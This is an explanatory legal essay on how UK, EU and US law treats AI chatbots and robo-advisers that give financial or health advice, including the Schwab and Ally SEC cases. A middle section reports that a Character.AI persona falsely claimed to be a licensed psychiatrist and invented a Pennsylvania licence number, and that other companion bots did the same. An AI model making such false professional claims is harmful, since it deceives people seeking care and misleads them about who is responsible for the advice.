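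In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a lawyer at a firm specialising in financial services, disputes the FCA's reasoning. He tested its position by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", but accepts that there are real legal complications. His objection has force because the perimeter depends on what a firm does. If a chatbot recommends a particular fund to a particular person, it is not obvious why its other uses should matter. The law also does not require the recommendation to be personal if the firm is unauthorised.

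A firm needs authorisation only if it carries on the activity "by way of business", so a developer that sells access to a general-purpose tool can argue that its business is not advising on investments. The Mills Review treats this as an open question and recommends that the FCA use legal experts to examine how the business test applies to such tools and how the line between advice and guidance works in a conversation. As the law stands, the FCA's distinction is easier to defend as a choice about which companies to pursue than as an interpretation of rules that are meant to apply regardless of technology.

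### What the Mills Review proposed and how the FCA responded

Sheldon Mills's review, published on 6 July 2026, first recommended that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose models to manage their money and what harm results. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter or leave things as they are. The review did not call for immediate regulation of chatbots. Mills suggested that, in the longer term, the FCA seek stronger powers, including direct powers under the UK's digital markets and consumer law.

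Part of the concern is fairness to firms inside the perimeter. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer *targeted support*, suggestions designed for groups of customers with common characteristics. A chatbot outside the perimeter can tailor its answer to one person's income, debts and pension without any of the obligations that authorised firms have. Mills also warned that referral fees and paid placement could make chatbots behave more like financial intermediaries before regulators adapt. A developer that earns money when a user opens an investment account would find it harder to argue that its business does not include advising on investments.

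The argument for leaving the regulatory perimeter alone is about access. Only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional regulated advice. If developers had to seek authorisation, some would probably stop their models from discussing investments, and many of the people who lost that help could not afford an adviser. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the models' answers, which is one reason Mills wanted evidence first.

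The FCA had not responded by 8 September (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI tests UK financial regulations' scope along with firms' cyber defenses*). On 19 October Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*). She acknowledged that the technology can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). She mainly asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers, but the FCA set no deadline for them.

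Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Changing the perimeter, the most far-reaching of Mills's options, is therefore unlikely in the near term. For now, a British user who loses money on a general-purpose chatbot's advice has to rely on ordinary contract, negligence and consumer protection law.

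### Users who think they are protected

In the FCA's survey of younger investors, 32% expected the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme to cover them if AI advice went wrong, though these protections may not apply. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 38% were happy to base an investment decision solely on AI output.

A larger survey for the FCA asked 5,026 consumers in April 2026 what recourse someone would have after taking investment advice from a general-purpose tool. Only 40% correctly said there was no formal route, EconoTimes reports. Some of the other 60% may not have known, rather than believing they were covered. Even so, the result is consistent with the smaller survey's, and this survey was not limited to young people.

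In the smaller survey, about 73% of respondents already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, so a warning that the chatbot may make mistakes would tell most of them nothing new. Fewer understood that nobody would compensate them for those mistakes. This suggests that if the FCA wants disclaimers to correct the misunderstanding it measured, they need to say that users would not be compensated.

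### The EU's personal recommendation test

Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, investment advice means a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in financial instruments. The recommendation must either take account of the person's circumstances or present the transaction as suitable for them, and it does not qualify if the firm issues it exclusively to the public. A stock note that is the same for every reader therefore falls outside the EU definition, and probably outside the US one too. A chatbot appears to give advice if it asks about a user's savings and then names a fund, or if it asks nothing but tells the user that a particular fund is right for them. Even when a recommendation to the public falls outside the definition, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires its producer to take reasonable care to present it objectively and to disclose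 their interests.

Of the two invented cases, this step affects only the stock site. In the US its uniform notes probably fall within the publisher exclusion, so the subscriber who lost $20,000 cannot rely on an adviser's fiduciary duty and will need another claim. That would change if the site added a chatbot that asked subscribers about their savings before recommending shares. In the UK the site would probably need authorisation for the notes alone. The health site gives no investment advice, so medical law determines whether it needed a licence.

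## What a robo-adviser owes its clients and how it is held to it

The operator of a personalised investment chatbot owes its users a fiduciary duty. The Advisers Act does not spell out this duty, but courts and the SEC have inferred it from the Act's ban on fraud by advisers. They rely mainly on *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), in which the Supreme Court treated an adviser's failure to disclose a conflict of interest as a kind of fraud.

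The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) gives the fullest official account of an adviser's duties. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of what the client wants. The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. An adviser must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. A footnote applies these duties in full to robo-advisers.

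Clients cannot waive the duty, although the contract can limit what the adviser must do. An adviser that is paid once for a financial plan will probably have no duty to monitor the account afterwards, but one that charges a continuing fee on the client's assets must keep monitoring them.

The SEC seldom needs to prove intent to establish fraud by a robo-adviser, so it rarely matters that software has no state of mind. Section 206(1) of the Act requires intent, but section 206(2) requires only simple negligence, and the negligence in question is that of the people who designed, approved and described the software.

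### What the software must ask

Before advising an ordinary investor, an adviser must make a reasonable inquiry into the person's finances, goals, investment experience and financial sophistication. A robo-adviser often has only a form, so it can't ask why a client gave a strange answer, as a human adviser could. In 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance, reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), on the problems this causes.

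Some questionnaires the staff reviewed asked for little more than age, income and financial goals. Some gave clients no chance to explain an answer, and some firms had no way for employees to follow up on contradictions. Suppose a client says she will need her money in two years but also wants the highest possible growth. Software that averages the two answers will build a portfolio of moderate risk, which suits neither aim. The staff suggested that the form alert the client to the contradiction or flag it for someone at the firm to review. They also suggested a warning when a client rejects the recommended portfolio and picks one that does not fit her answers.

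These are suggestions, and a firm can meet its duty in other ways. A short form may be enough for a narrow service if the firm describes it that way. A firm whose software ignores tax and debt should not let clients think they are getting a full financial plan. If a client lies, an adviser that reasonably relies on the answers has not broken its duty.

The staff had fixed forms in mind when they warned firms not to imply that they consider information they ignore. A firm that uses a form can avoid this by stating that it considers only the answers. A chatbot can ask the follow-up questions that those forms lacked, but users will also mention things in passing that the model fails to take into account. A user who has told a chatbot about $15,000 of credit card debt will reasonably assume that its advice on buying shares accounts for the debt.

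### Testing the code and checking the facts

Registered advisers must have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. For robo-advisers, SEC staff suggested that these policies cover testing the code before launch and periodically afterwards, monitoring its performance, telling clients about changes that may materially affect their portfolios, and overseeing any outside company that develops or owns the code. An adviser that licenses a model from a developer therefore still has to check that the model works.

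A form is much easier to test than a chatbot. Ten questions with four possible answers each produce 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer can check the portfolio each one produces. A chatbot accepts any sentence a user can type and may answer the same question differently on different days, so the firm can test only a sample. Neither the 2017 guidance nor the 2019 interpretation indicates how large or varied a reasonable sample would be.

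Theodore Edwards, a lawyer writing in Law360 (2026), argues that AI does not change the duty. He expects a firm to be able to explain in plain English what a model does and why it suits its purpose, to investigate odd results, and to withdraw tools that stop performing as expected. He also recommends direct human oversight where the risk is high, such as in unusual client communications. This last recommendation is hard for a chatbot operator to follow, because nearly every personalised conversation is unusual and reviewing them all would remove most of the cost saving.

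The duty of care also requires an adviser to investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, and the SEC has taken action against an adviser who recommended securities without doing so. A service that chooses from a short list of funds can have staff check each fund in advance, but a language model that discusses individual companies can make up a fact about any of them. A firm that never checks the model's output against company accounts would struggle to show that it had investigated those companies.

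SEC examiners found many robo-advisers falling short even before firms could connect ChatGPT to a customer's account. They sent a deficiency letter, which lists problems for a firm to correct, to nearly every robo-adviser they examined, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper. Most had inadequate compliance programmes, typically because they lacked written policies or did not test regularly, and more than half had problems with their advertising. The examiners published these results in 2021.

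### What uninvested cash costs a client

The firm that sets an algorithm's rules can build its own interests into them. In the SEC's two main conflict cases against robo-advisers, the firms did this through the share of each account they kept in cash. Holding cash makes sense for some investors, but it is also profitable for a firm whose sister bank takes the deposits, pays the client a little interest and lends the money at a higher rate.

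Suppose a robo-adviser charges no advisory fee on a $10,000 account and keeps 30% of it in cash. At illustrative rates, the $3,000 in cash earns 0.5%, or $15 a year, while a money-market fund, a low-risk fund that holds short-term debt, pays 4%, or $120. The client forgoes $105 a year, or 1.05% of the account. A competitor that kept no cash and charged a 0.25% advisory fee would cost $25 a year. At these rates, the no-fee account costs more than the competitor's once cash exceeds about 7% of the portfolio.

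The result depends heavily on interest rates. If money-market funds paid 1%, the same client would forgo only $15. In a year when shares and bonds both fall, as they did in 2022, an account with 30% in cash may do better than a fully invested one. Clients can judge the trade-off only if the firm explains how it chose the cash share and who earns money from it.

### Schwab and Ally

Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory or hidden fees. Between March 2015 and November 2018, its portfolios held 6% to 29.4% of clients' assets in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined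 how much cash to hold. But Schwab's data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

Schwab drafted marketing materials that would have disclosed the fixed cash rates and the possible conflict to clients, according to Shearman's *SEC Brings Action Against Investment Advisers For Allegedly Misleading Robo-Adviser Clients*. The SEC alleged that Schwab's leaders had the drafts rewritten after two articles in February 2015 criticised robo-advisers for holding too much cash.

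Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement totaled $186,536,861, according to NYU SEED, a database of enforcement actions. That included a $135 million penalty, about $46 million in disgorgement (giving up improper gains), and $5.6 million in interest. The SEC said the money would go to harmed clients.

Ally Invest Advisors ran a smaller version of the same business model. From September 2019 it kept 30% of each "Cash-Enhanced" account in cash and charged no advisory fee. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), an outside clearing broker held the clients' cash and deposited it at several banks, including Ally's. The clearing broker collected the interest and passed part of it to Ally's affiliated brokerage as a rebate. Ally had chosen 30% partly to replace the advisory fee, and it did not adequately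 disclose this until August 2025. For three years Ally also recommended this account by default to new robo-adviser clients.

The SEC also objected to Ally telling clients that it managed their portfolios using Modern Portfolio Theory, a method of balancing risk against expected return. Ally had applied the theory only to the 70% that it invested in securities.

Ally settled in March 2026 for a $500,000 penalty, also without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was about $6 for each of the 79,943 advisory clients it had reported the year before. The money went to the US Treasury, and affected clients were entitled only to a copy of the order.

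The Ally order contains no finding that any client lost money, because the SEC's theory was negligent non-disclosure. Ally had a material conflict and failed to explain it, so clients could not give informed consent. The SEC did not have to show that 30% was too much cash or that clients would have earned more elsewhere. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* points out that the SEC under its chair, Paul Atkins, has relied on disclosure failures rather than the broader duty of care in all but one of its fiduciary cases. It also calls the order's explanation of why the conflict was material brief and mostly conclusory. That could be a weak point in a contested case, since a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that advisers need to disclose only material conflicts.

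A disclosure theory makes it easier for the SEC to act but does little for a client who wants compensation. The client still has to prove a loss, and the findings in Ally's settlement do not bind anyone in another case. The Schwab and Ally cases also give little guidance on bad advice. A robo-adviser that disclosed every conflict and then put thousands of retirees into speculative shares would very probably breach its duty of care, but neither case shows how the SEC would prove a breach when an algorithm gave the advice.

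### The abandoned rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have reduced its reliance on disclosure. Firms would have had to evaluate their use of predictive analytics and similar technologies in dealings with investors, and to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest (Ceresney, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023, *SEC Proposes Rule to Eliminate or Neutralize Conflicts*). Under the rule, a firm in Ally's position might have had to change how it set the cash share, whereas the order Ally received did not require it to hold less cash.

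The case for such a rule is that few people read disclosures. SEC staff acknowledged in 2017 that clients are unlikely to read or understand dense ones, and a robo-adviser may have nobody available to explain them. Critics objected largely to the rule's cost and reach. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers* (2023) warned that it would significantly expand the existing fiduciary framework and require extensive testing and governance. A small firm might have found it cheaper to drop the technology.

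The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 in its notice *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). It was one of 14 proposals the agency withdrew together, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), and any new attempt would have to start with a new proposal. The 2019 interpretation still applies. Under it, disclosure and consent alone do not satisfy the duty to act in the client's best interest, so a firm could still be in breach even if it disclosed a cash share that did not benefit the client.

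Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* (2026) reports that the SEC's examination priorities for 2026 include whether automated recommendations match what firms have told clients. But in *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects staff cuts to lead to more off-site examinations and a greater focus on larger advisers, which suggests that a small chatbot operator could go for years without a visit.

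### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two advisers over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used AI and its clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it did not have that capability. It paid $225,000. Global Predictions, a San Francisco firm that falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

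Both firms also broke the SEC's Marketing Rule, which bars registered advisers from publishing advertisements that contain untrue statements of material fact. The SEC did not need to show that either firm had given poor advice. The same rule would apply to an adviser that did use AI but exaggerated its accuracy, for example by promising that its chatbot never made up figures.

### Why clients rarely recover their losses through the Act

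Schwab's clients received money because the SEC took up their case. The Advisers Act gives clients little power to recover money themselves. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder in a mortgage investment trust sued the trust's adviser. The Supreme Court held that section 206, the ban on fraud, does not allow clients to sue for damages. It found only a limited remedy in section 215, which voids contracts that violate the Act. A client can ask a federal court to cancel the contract, stop the adviser from continuing it and order restitution, which is the return of what the client paid, less the value of anything the adviser provided in exchange. The Court ruled that restitution does not cover a fall in the value of the client's investments.

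This remedy can be small. Even if the publisher in the stock case were an adviser, the subscriber could recover at most the $240 price of a year's subscription, against a loss of $20,000. A client with a "free" robo-adviser could recover even less. There is no advisory fee to return, so the client would have to persuade a court that the interest forgone on the cash was a form of payment.

Clients who want their investment losses back usually have to rely on state law. They can sue for breach of fiduciary duty or negligence, and some states' securities statutes let defrauded clients recover losses from an adviser. Being a client also helps them overcome the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. The SEC left these state duties alone in 2019 and noted that they may differ from the federal standard.

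State law works badly for small losses. Few people would hire a lawyer over $105 a year, so clients like Schwab's need a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. But the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA) bars most large state-law class actions that allege deception in connection with trades in nationally traded securities.

Courts applied this bar to a suit by three Schwab robo-adviser clients, who alleged that excess cash had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains. A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2022, as InvestmentNews' *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser* (2022) reported three days before the SEC announced its $187 million settlement over the same product. The clients argued on appeal that their complaint concerned cash, not securities. The Ninth Circuit answered in *Lauren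 Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023) that complaining about too much cash means complaining that Schwab should have traded securities differently. The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent, but its reasoning would apply to most complaints about how an algorithm divides a portfolio.

SLUSA does not block every claim. In *Anderson v. Edward D. Jones*, the same appeals court found that clients who complained of being moved into unsuitable fee-based accounts had not alleged misconduct that was material to a securities trade, as Troutman Pepper (2021) explains. A robo-adviser's clients might therefore have a better chance if they complain about the type of account or the fee rather than the investments. SLUSA also does not stop a client from suing alone.

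Private investors' main federal alternative is to sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud. They must prove that the defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, although negligence was enough in the SEC's case against Ally. A client misled by a chatbot's invented figure would need evidence such as internal test results showing that the firm knew how often the chatbot invented figures and kept using it.

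Many advisory contracts also require *arbitration*, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Arbitrators can award damages under state law, often faster than a judge would. But the hearings are private, the rights of appeal are narrow, and the contract may forbid group claims. Arbitration may still be the most practical route for a client who has lost $20,000, but the filing fee alone could exceed a loss of $105.

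British clients of an authorised robo-adviser are better placed. They can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. For many FCA rules, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also lets private individuals sue a firm for losses caused by a breach. The US Supreme Court refused to find a similar right in the Advisers Act.

In the invented stock case, the publisher exclusion probably exempts the site from these duties. If the site lost that exclusion, publishing an unchecked earnings figure could breach the duty of care and expose it to an SEC penalty. However, the SEC has left open how far the Act applies to impersonal advice. The subscriber would still need a state-law or fraud claim to recover the $20,000. The duties do not apply to the site in the invented health case.

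## When automated health advice counts as unlicensed medicine or a medical device

Every US state requires a license to practice medicine, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended to diagnose or treat disease, including software. The health site that attributed a reader's calf pain and breathlessness to muscle strain may have broken both sets of rules.

Unlicensed practice covers both doing a doctor's work, such as diagnosing, treating or prescribing, and presenting oneself as licensed. A site can do either without the other. For example, a site that names the cause of a reader's leg pain under a banner saying "we are not doctors" may be diagnosing, even though it doesn't present itself as licensed.

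### Doing a doctor's work

Statutes defining the practice of medicine are very broad. In California, anyone without a medical licence who diagnoses or prescribes for any physical or mental condition commits a crime. The maximum fine is $10,000, and the maximum sentence is a year in county jail, or three years if the case is treated as a felony. The law literally covers a gym trainer who tells a client she has pulled a hamstring. Prosecutors do not bring such cases, and publishers of medical encyclopaedias have never needed a licence, so it is difficult to decide where general information ends and the practice of medicine begins.

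New York's highest court faced a similar problem in 1967, when it let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a collection of do-it-yourself legal forms that a local lawyers' association considered unlicensed legal practice. The court allowed the book because Dacey had no relationship with any particular reader. *Lowe* later drew much the same distinction between general publications and personal advice for stock newsletters. The health site gave personal advice, since its reply concerned one person's leg.

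The site's lawyers could still argue that readers know they are typing into a web page, that any symptom guide names likely causes, and that a rule broad enough to cover the reply might also cover search engines. A medical board would probably need an expert to explain why the reply was a diagnosis. The exact wording would matter, because "Calf pain with breathlessness can mean a blood clot, so call an ambulance" is much closer to a first-aid leaflet than "it is muscle strain" is.

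Ontario has a more usable test. When it is foreseeable that a person will rely on what they are told, only certain professionals there may tell them that a disease or disorder is causing their symptoms. The muscle-strain reply closely fits that description, although a lawyer might dispute whether a strain is a "disorder". Britain lets anyone do most of a doctor's work, apart from particular acts such as prescribing, but punishes people who falsely claim to be registered doctors.

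Patients and their families have started to argue that ChatGPT does a doctor's work. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it in effect practised medicine by designing a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another suit, over advice on mental health treatment. Both suits rely on California law, and their allegations are unproven. The epilepsy claim looks stronger than a similar claim about the muscle-strain reply would be, because a dosing schedule for one patient's drug is hard to describe as general information.

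Licensing statutes rarely let patients sue for damages, so claimants mostly use a breach of one as evidence of negligence. The claim closest to the hypothetical health case is former pastor Scott Winters's suit against OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

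A website cannot avoid these statutes by setting up in a lenient state. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a New Jersey licence to consult remotely with patients in the state. The court did not apply the strictest free speech test. By the same logic, a health site open to all Americans has to consider the law of every state.

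### The Pennsylvania suit

Holding out, or falsely claiming to be licensed, is easier to prove against software because the transcript records the claim. A medical board can check its own register to show that a licence number is invented, without calling an expert.

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in the state's Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. The board relied on its ordinary licensing statute rather than a new AI law, as Brown points out in *No AI Law, No Problem*.

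According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's complaint, an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether the assessment could show if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

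The chatbot then claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration with Britain's General Medical Council. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid licence to practise medicine in the state. By mid-April Emilie had logged about 45,500 user interactions, though these may have come from far fewer people.

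Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act bars anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or using a title such as "physician", or any other means, to suggest that they are authorised to practise. The complaint's single count concentrates on the title and the licence number. The board could also have argued that talk of depression and an assessment amounted to a doctor's work, but it had less need to. The law firm Cooley (2026) considers the bar for a violation low and thinks each of Emilie's claims could serve as evidence on its own.

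The board asks only for a cease-and-desist order, not a fine or compensation for users. The state's Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, but the complaint does not request one. If the board proves its case, the Act requires the court to bar the company from practising medicine until it has a licence.

Character.AI replies that its users create the characters, which are fictional and used for entertainment and role-play. In the chats, it warns users to treat everything as fiction and not to rely on characters for professional advice. The reply has some force, since "You are her patient" reads like a stage direction, and an actor who plays a surgeon on television is not practising surgery.

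But Emilie gave a licence number to a man who had described symptoms of depression and asked directly about its credentials. The number also weakens the attempt to hold users responsible, because although a user may have chosen the title "Doctor of psychiatry", the company's model probably made up the number during the conversation. It is an open question whether a fictional setting excuses such a false claim, and the answer matters beyond Pennsylvania. Other states with similarly broad statutes could copy the suit, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026).

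The holding-out theory works best against role-playing products. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how the newsroom Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's test on popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. The test was small, and the reporter steered some answers. Replika's character, for instance, gave advice only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. Still, the results suggest that a ban on holding out would miss much of the health advice people get from AI, because general-purpose chatbots give it without claiming a licence.

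### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, including claims by injured users, but generally not a state's action to enforce its licensing laws, so Pennsylvania's board can continue its case.

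Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with the company's outstanding regulatory problems, including the Pennsylvania suit. They wanted any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company's draft sale contract for the platform included none of the states' nine conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The court could still add conditions when it approves the sale.

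Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

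If the sale goes through, Pennsylvania will be suing a company that no longer runs the chatbot. An order against that company would not restrain the new operator, so the board would have to add the buyer to the suit or file a new one. The buyer has promised to maintain the platform's safety standards, and it would face the same statute if characters like Emilie stayed on the platform. The suit may well end without a ruling on whether a chatbot playing a fictional doctor can break the law.

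### Statutes written for AI

Several legislatures have passed laws that partly clarify whether the old statutes apply to software. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's restrictions on medical titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles in its advertising or functions. It also bans words that imply that a licensed human is providing the advice. Both publishers and model developers can break the law. A site that advertises "answers from our doctors" when a model writes them would clearly do so, but one that promises "accurate AI health answers" probably would not.

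Cooley reports that Delaware's HB 191 bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from practising medicine or using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". It also forbids the state to license such an entity. The ban on practising medicine could cover a diagnosis given without a title, although a court would have to decide what counts as practising. In practice, Delaware would have to act against the company that runs the software.

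Tennessee's SB 1580 is narrower. It stops companies from advertising or representing that an AI system can act as a qualified mental health professional.

Illinois and Nevada go further and restrict what AI does as well as what companies claim about it. A 2025 Illinois law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They can use AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care that would require a licence if a person provided it.

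*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee fits the description only loosely, because SB 1580 governs claims about a chatbot and not what the chatbot may discuss.

Most of these laws leave enforcement to the state. A bill proposed in New York, Senate Bill 7263, would be more useful to an injured user. It would make a chatbot's operator liable if the chatbot gave a substantive answer that would be the crime of unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The operator would be liable even if it told users that they were talking to a machine. The bill applies to medicine, law and other licensed professions, but it does not cover developers that only license their technology to the operator.

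| Law | Who can act | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Health licensing boards and enforcement agencies | Sanctions under existing licensing law, with each use of a banned term a separate violation |
| Illinois therapy law | State licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | State health authorities | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Attorney general and private claimants | $5,000 per violation, and private damages under consumer protection law |
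| New York Senate Bill 7263 (proposed) | Injured users | Actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful |

If Illinois counted each client as a separate violation, the operator of a therapy chatbot with 50 clients in the state could owe $500,000 in penalties. The clients would receive none of that money and would have to sue for compensation under general law.

The New York bill would make the business that chose to offer the answers compensate the injured person. But it borrows its test from offences so broad that operators could not easily tell which answers were illegal. The safe course would be to block all health questions, including those where the right answer is to call an ambulance. About a third of American adults use chatbots for health, so a badly drafted test could do real harm. A narrower bill might limit liability to answers that give a diagnosis or discourage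 someone from seeking care, which would still cover the muscle-strain reply.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order does not cancel any state law by itself, as Cooley notes. It is probably less of a threat to Pennsylvania's board than to Illinois, because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act does not mention AI.

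### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah lets some companies do things under supervision that other states punish. A state office can sign a *regulatory mitigation* agreement with a company, which relaxes the usual penalties while the company tests its product on agreed terms. Utah has used such an agreement for ElizaChat, a mental health chat app.

Utah went further in January 2026 with a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. At launch, the pilot covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, at $4 a renewal, and excluded painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The software can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, so it does not decide which treatment a patient should start.

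The system confirms that the patient is in Utah, retrieves the prescription history and asks questions like those a doctor would ask before a renewal. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone in that class.

Those 250 reviews would catch a common error but could easily miss a rare one. If doctors found no harmful mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 harmful renewals in every 10,000. This figure comes from a standard rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases to get the upper limit at 95% confidence. The real rate may be far lower, but only checking beyond the first 250 could establish that.

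The argument for the pilot is that renewals are mostly routine, and patients who cannot get an appointment may stop taking their medicine. The argument against it is that a renewal also gives a doctor a chance to notice that a patient has lost weight or started another drug, changes the patient may not mention to software that does not ask about them.

Doctronic bears the primary risk if a renewal goes wrong. Utah's scheme covers matters such as fines, time to correct violations and restitution to users, and these terms do not amount to immunity from an injured patient's suit. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI and holds it to the standard expected of a doctor. The patient would therefore have an insured company to sue, which a reader harmed by a small website may not have.

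Utah can relax its own laws but cannot exempt a company from federal rules on medical devices or on who may prescribe drugs. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared the product. The bill suggests that at least some legislators doubt current federal law allows this.

### When software becomes a medical device

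Under federal law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. The FDA does not have to accept the company's description of that intention. It can look at the product's design, website, advertising and actual use, as Cooley explains, and a disclaimer does not change the result. For example, a company whose website invites people to "find out what is causing your leg pain" has described a diagnostic product.

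In 2016, Congress excluded some health software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers general wellness software unrelated to disease, such as a sleep diary. Another covers *clinical decision support*, software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and it cannot analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.

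The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026, mostly in industry's favour. For instance, it relaxed its approach to wellness wearables and to software that gives a doctor a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Neither change helps the invented health site, because its readers are not health professionals and a question about calf pain and breathlessness concerns a possible disease.

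An older FDA policy might help a better-designed site. Under it, the agency generally chooses not to enforce device rules against certain low-risk software, including tools that turn a checklist of symptoms into a list of possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. The health site gave only one cause and no advice to seek care. To rely on the policy, a publisher would have to make its model list the dangerous possibilities and explain when they need urgent attention. Even then, the policy only states the FDA's priorities, which the agency can change.

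The developer of a general-purpose model has a stronger argument that it does not make a medical device, because it sells the model for thousands of uses. That argument weakens as developers build their own health products. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the invented case, the website is more likely than the developer to count as the device maker, because it offered a general-purpose model to the public for questions about symptoms.

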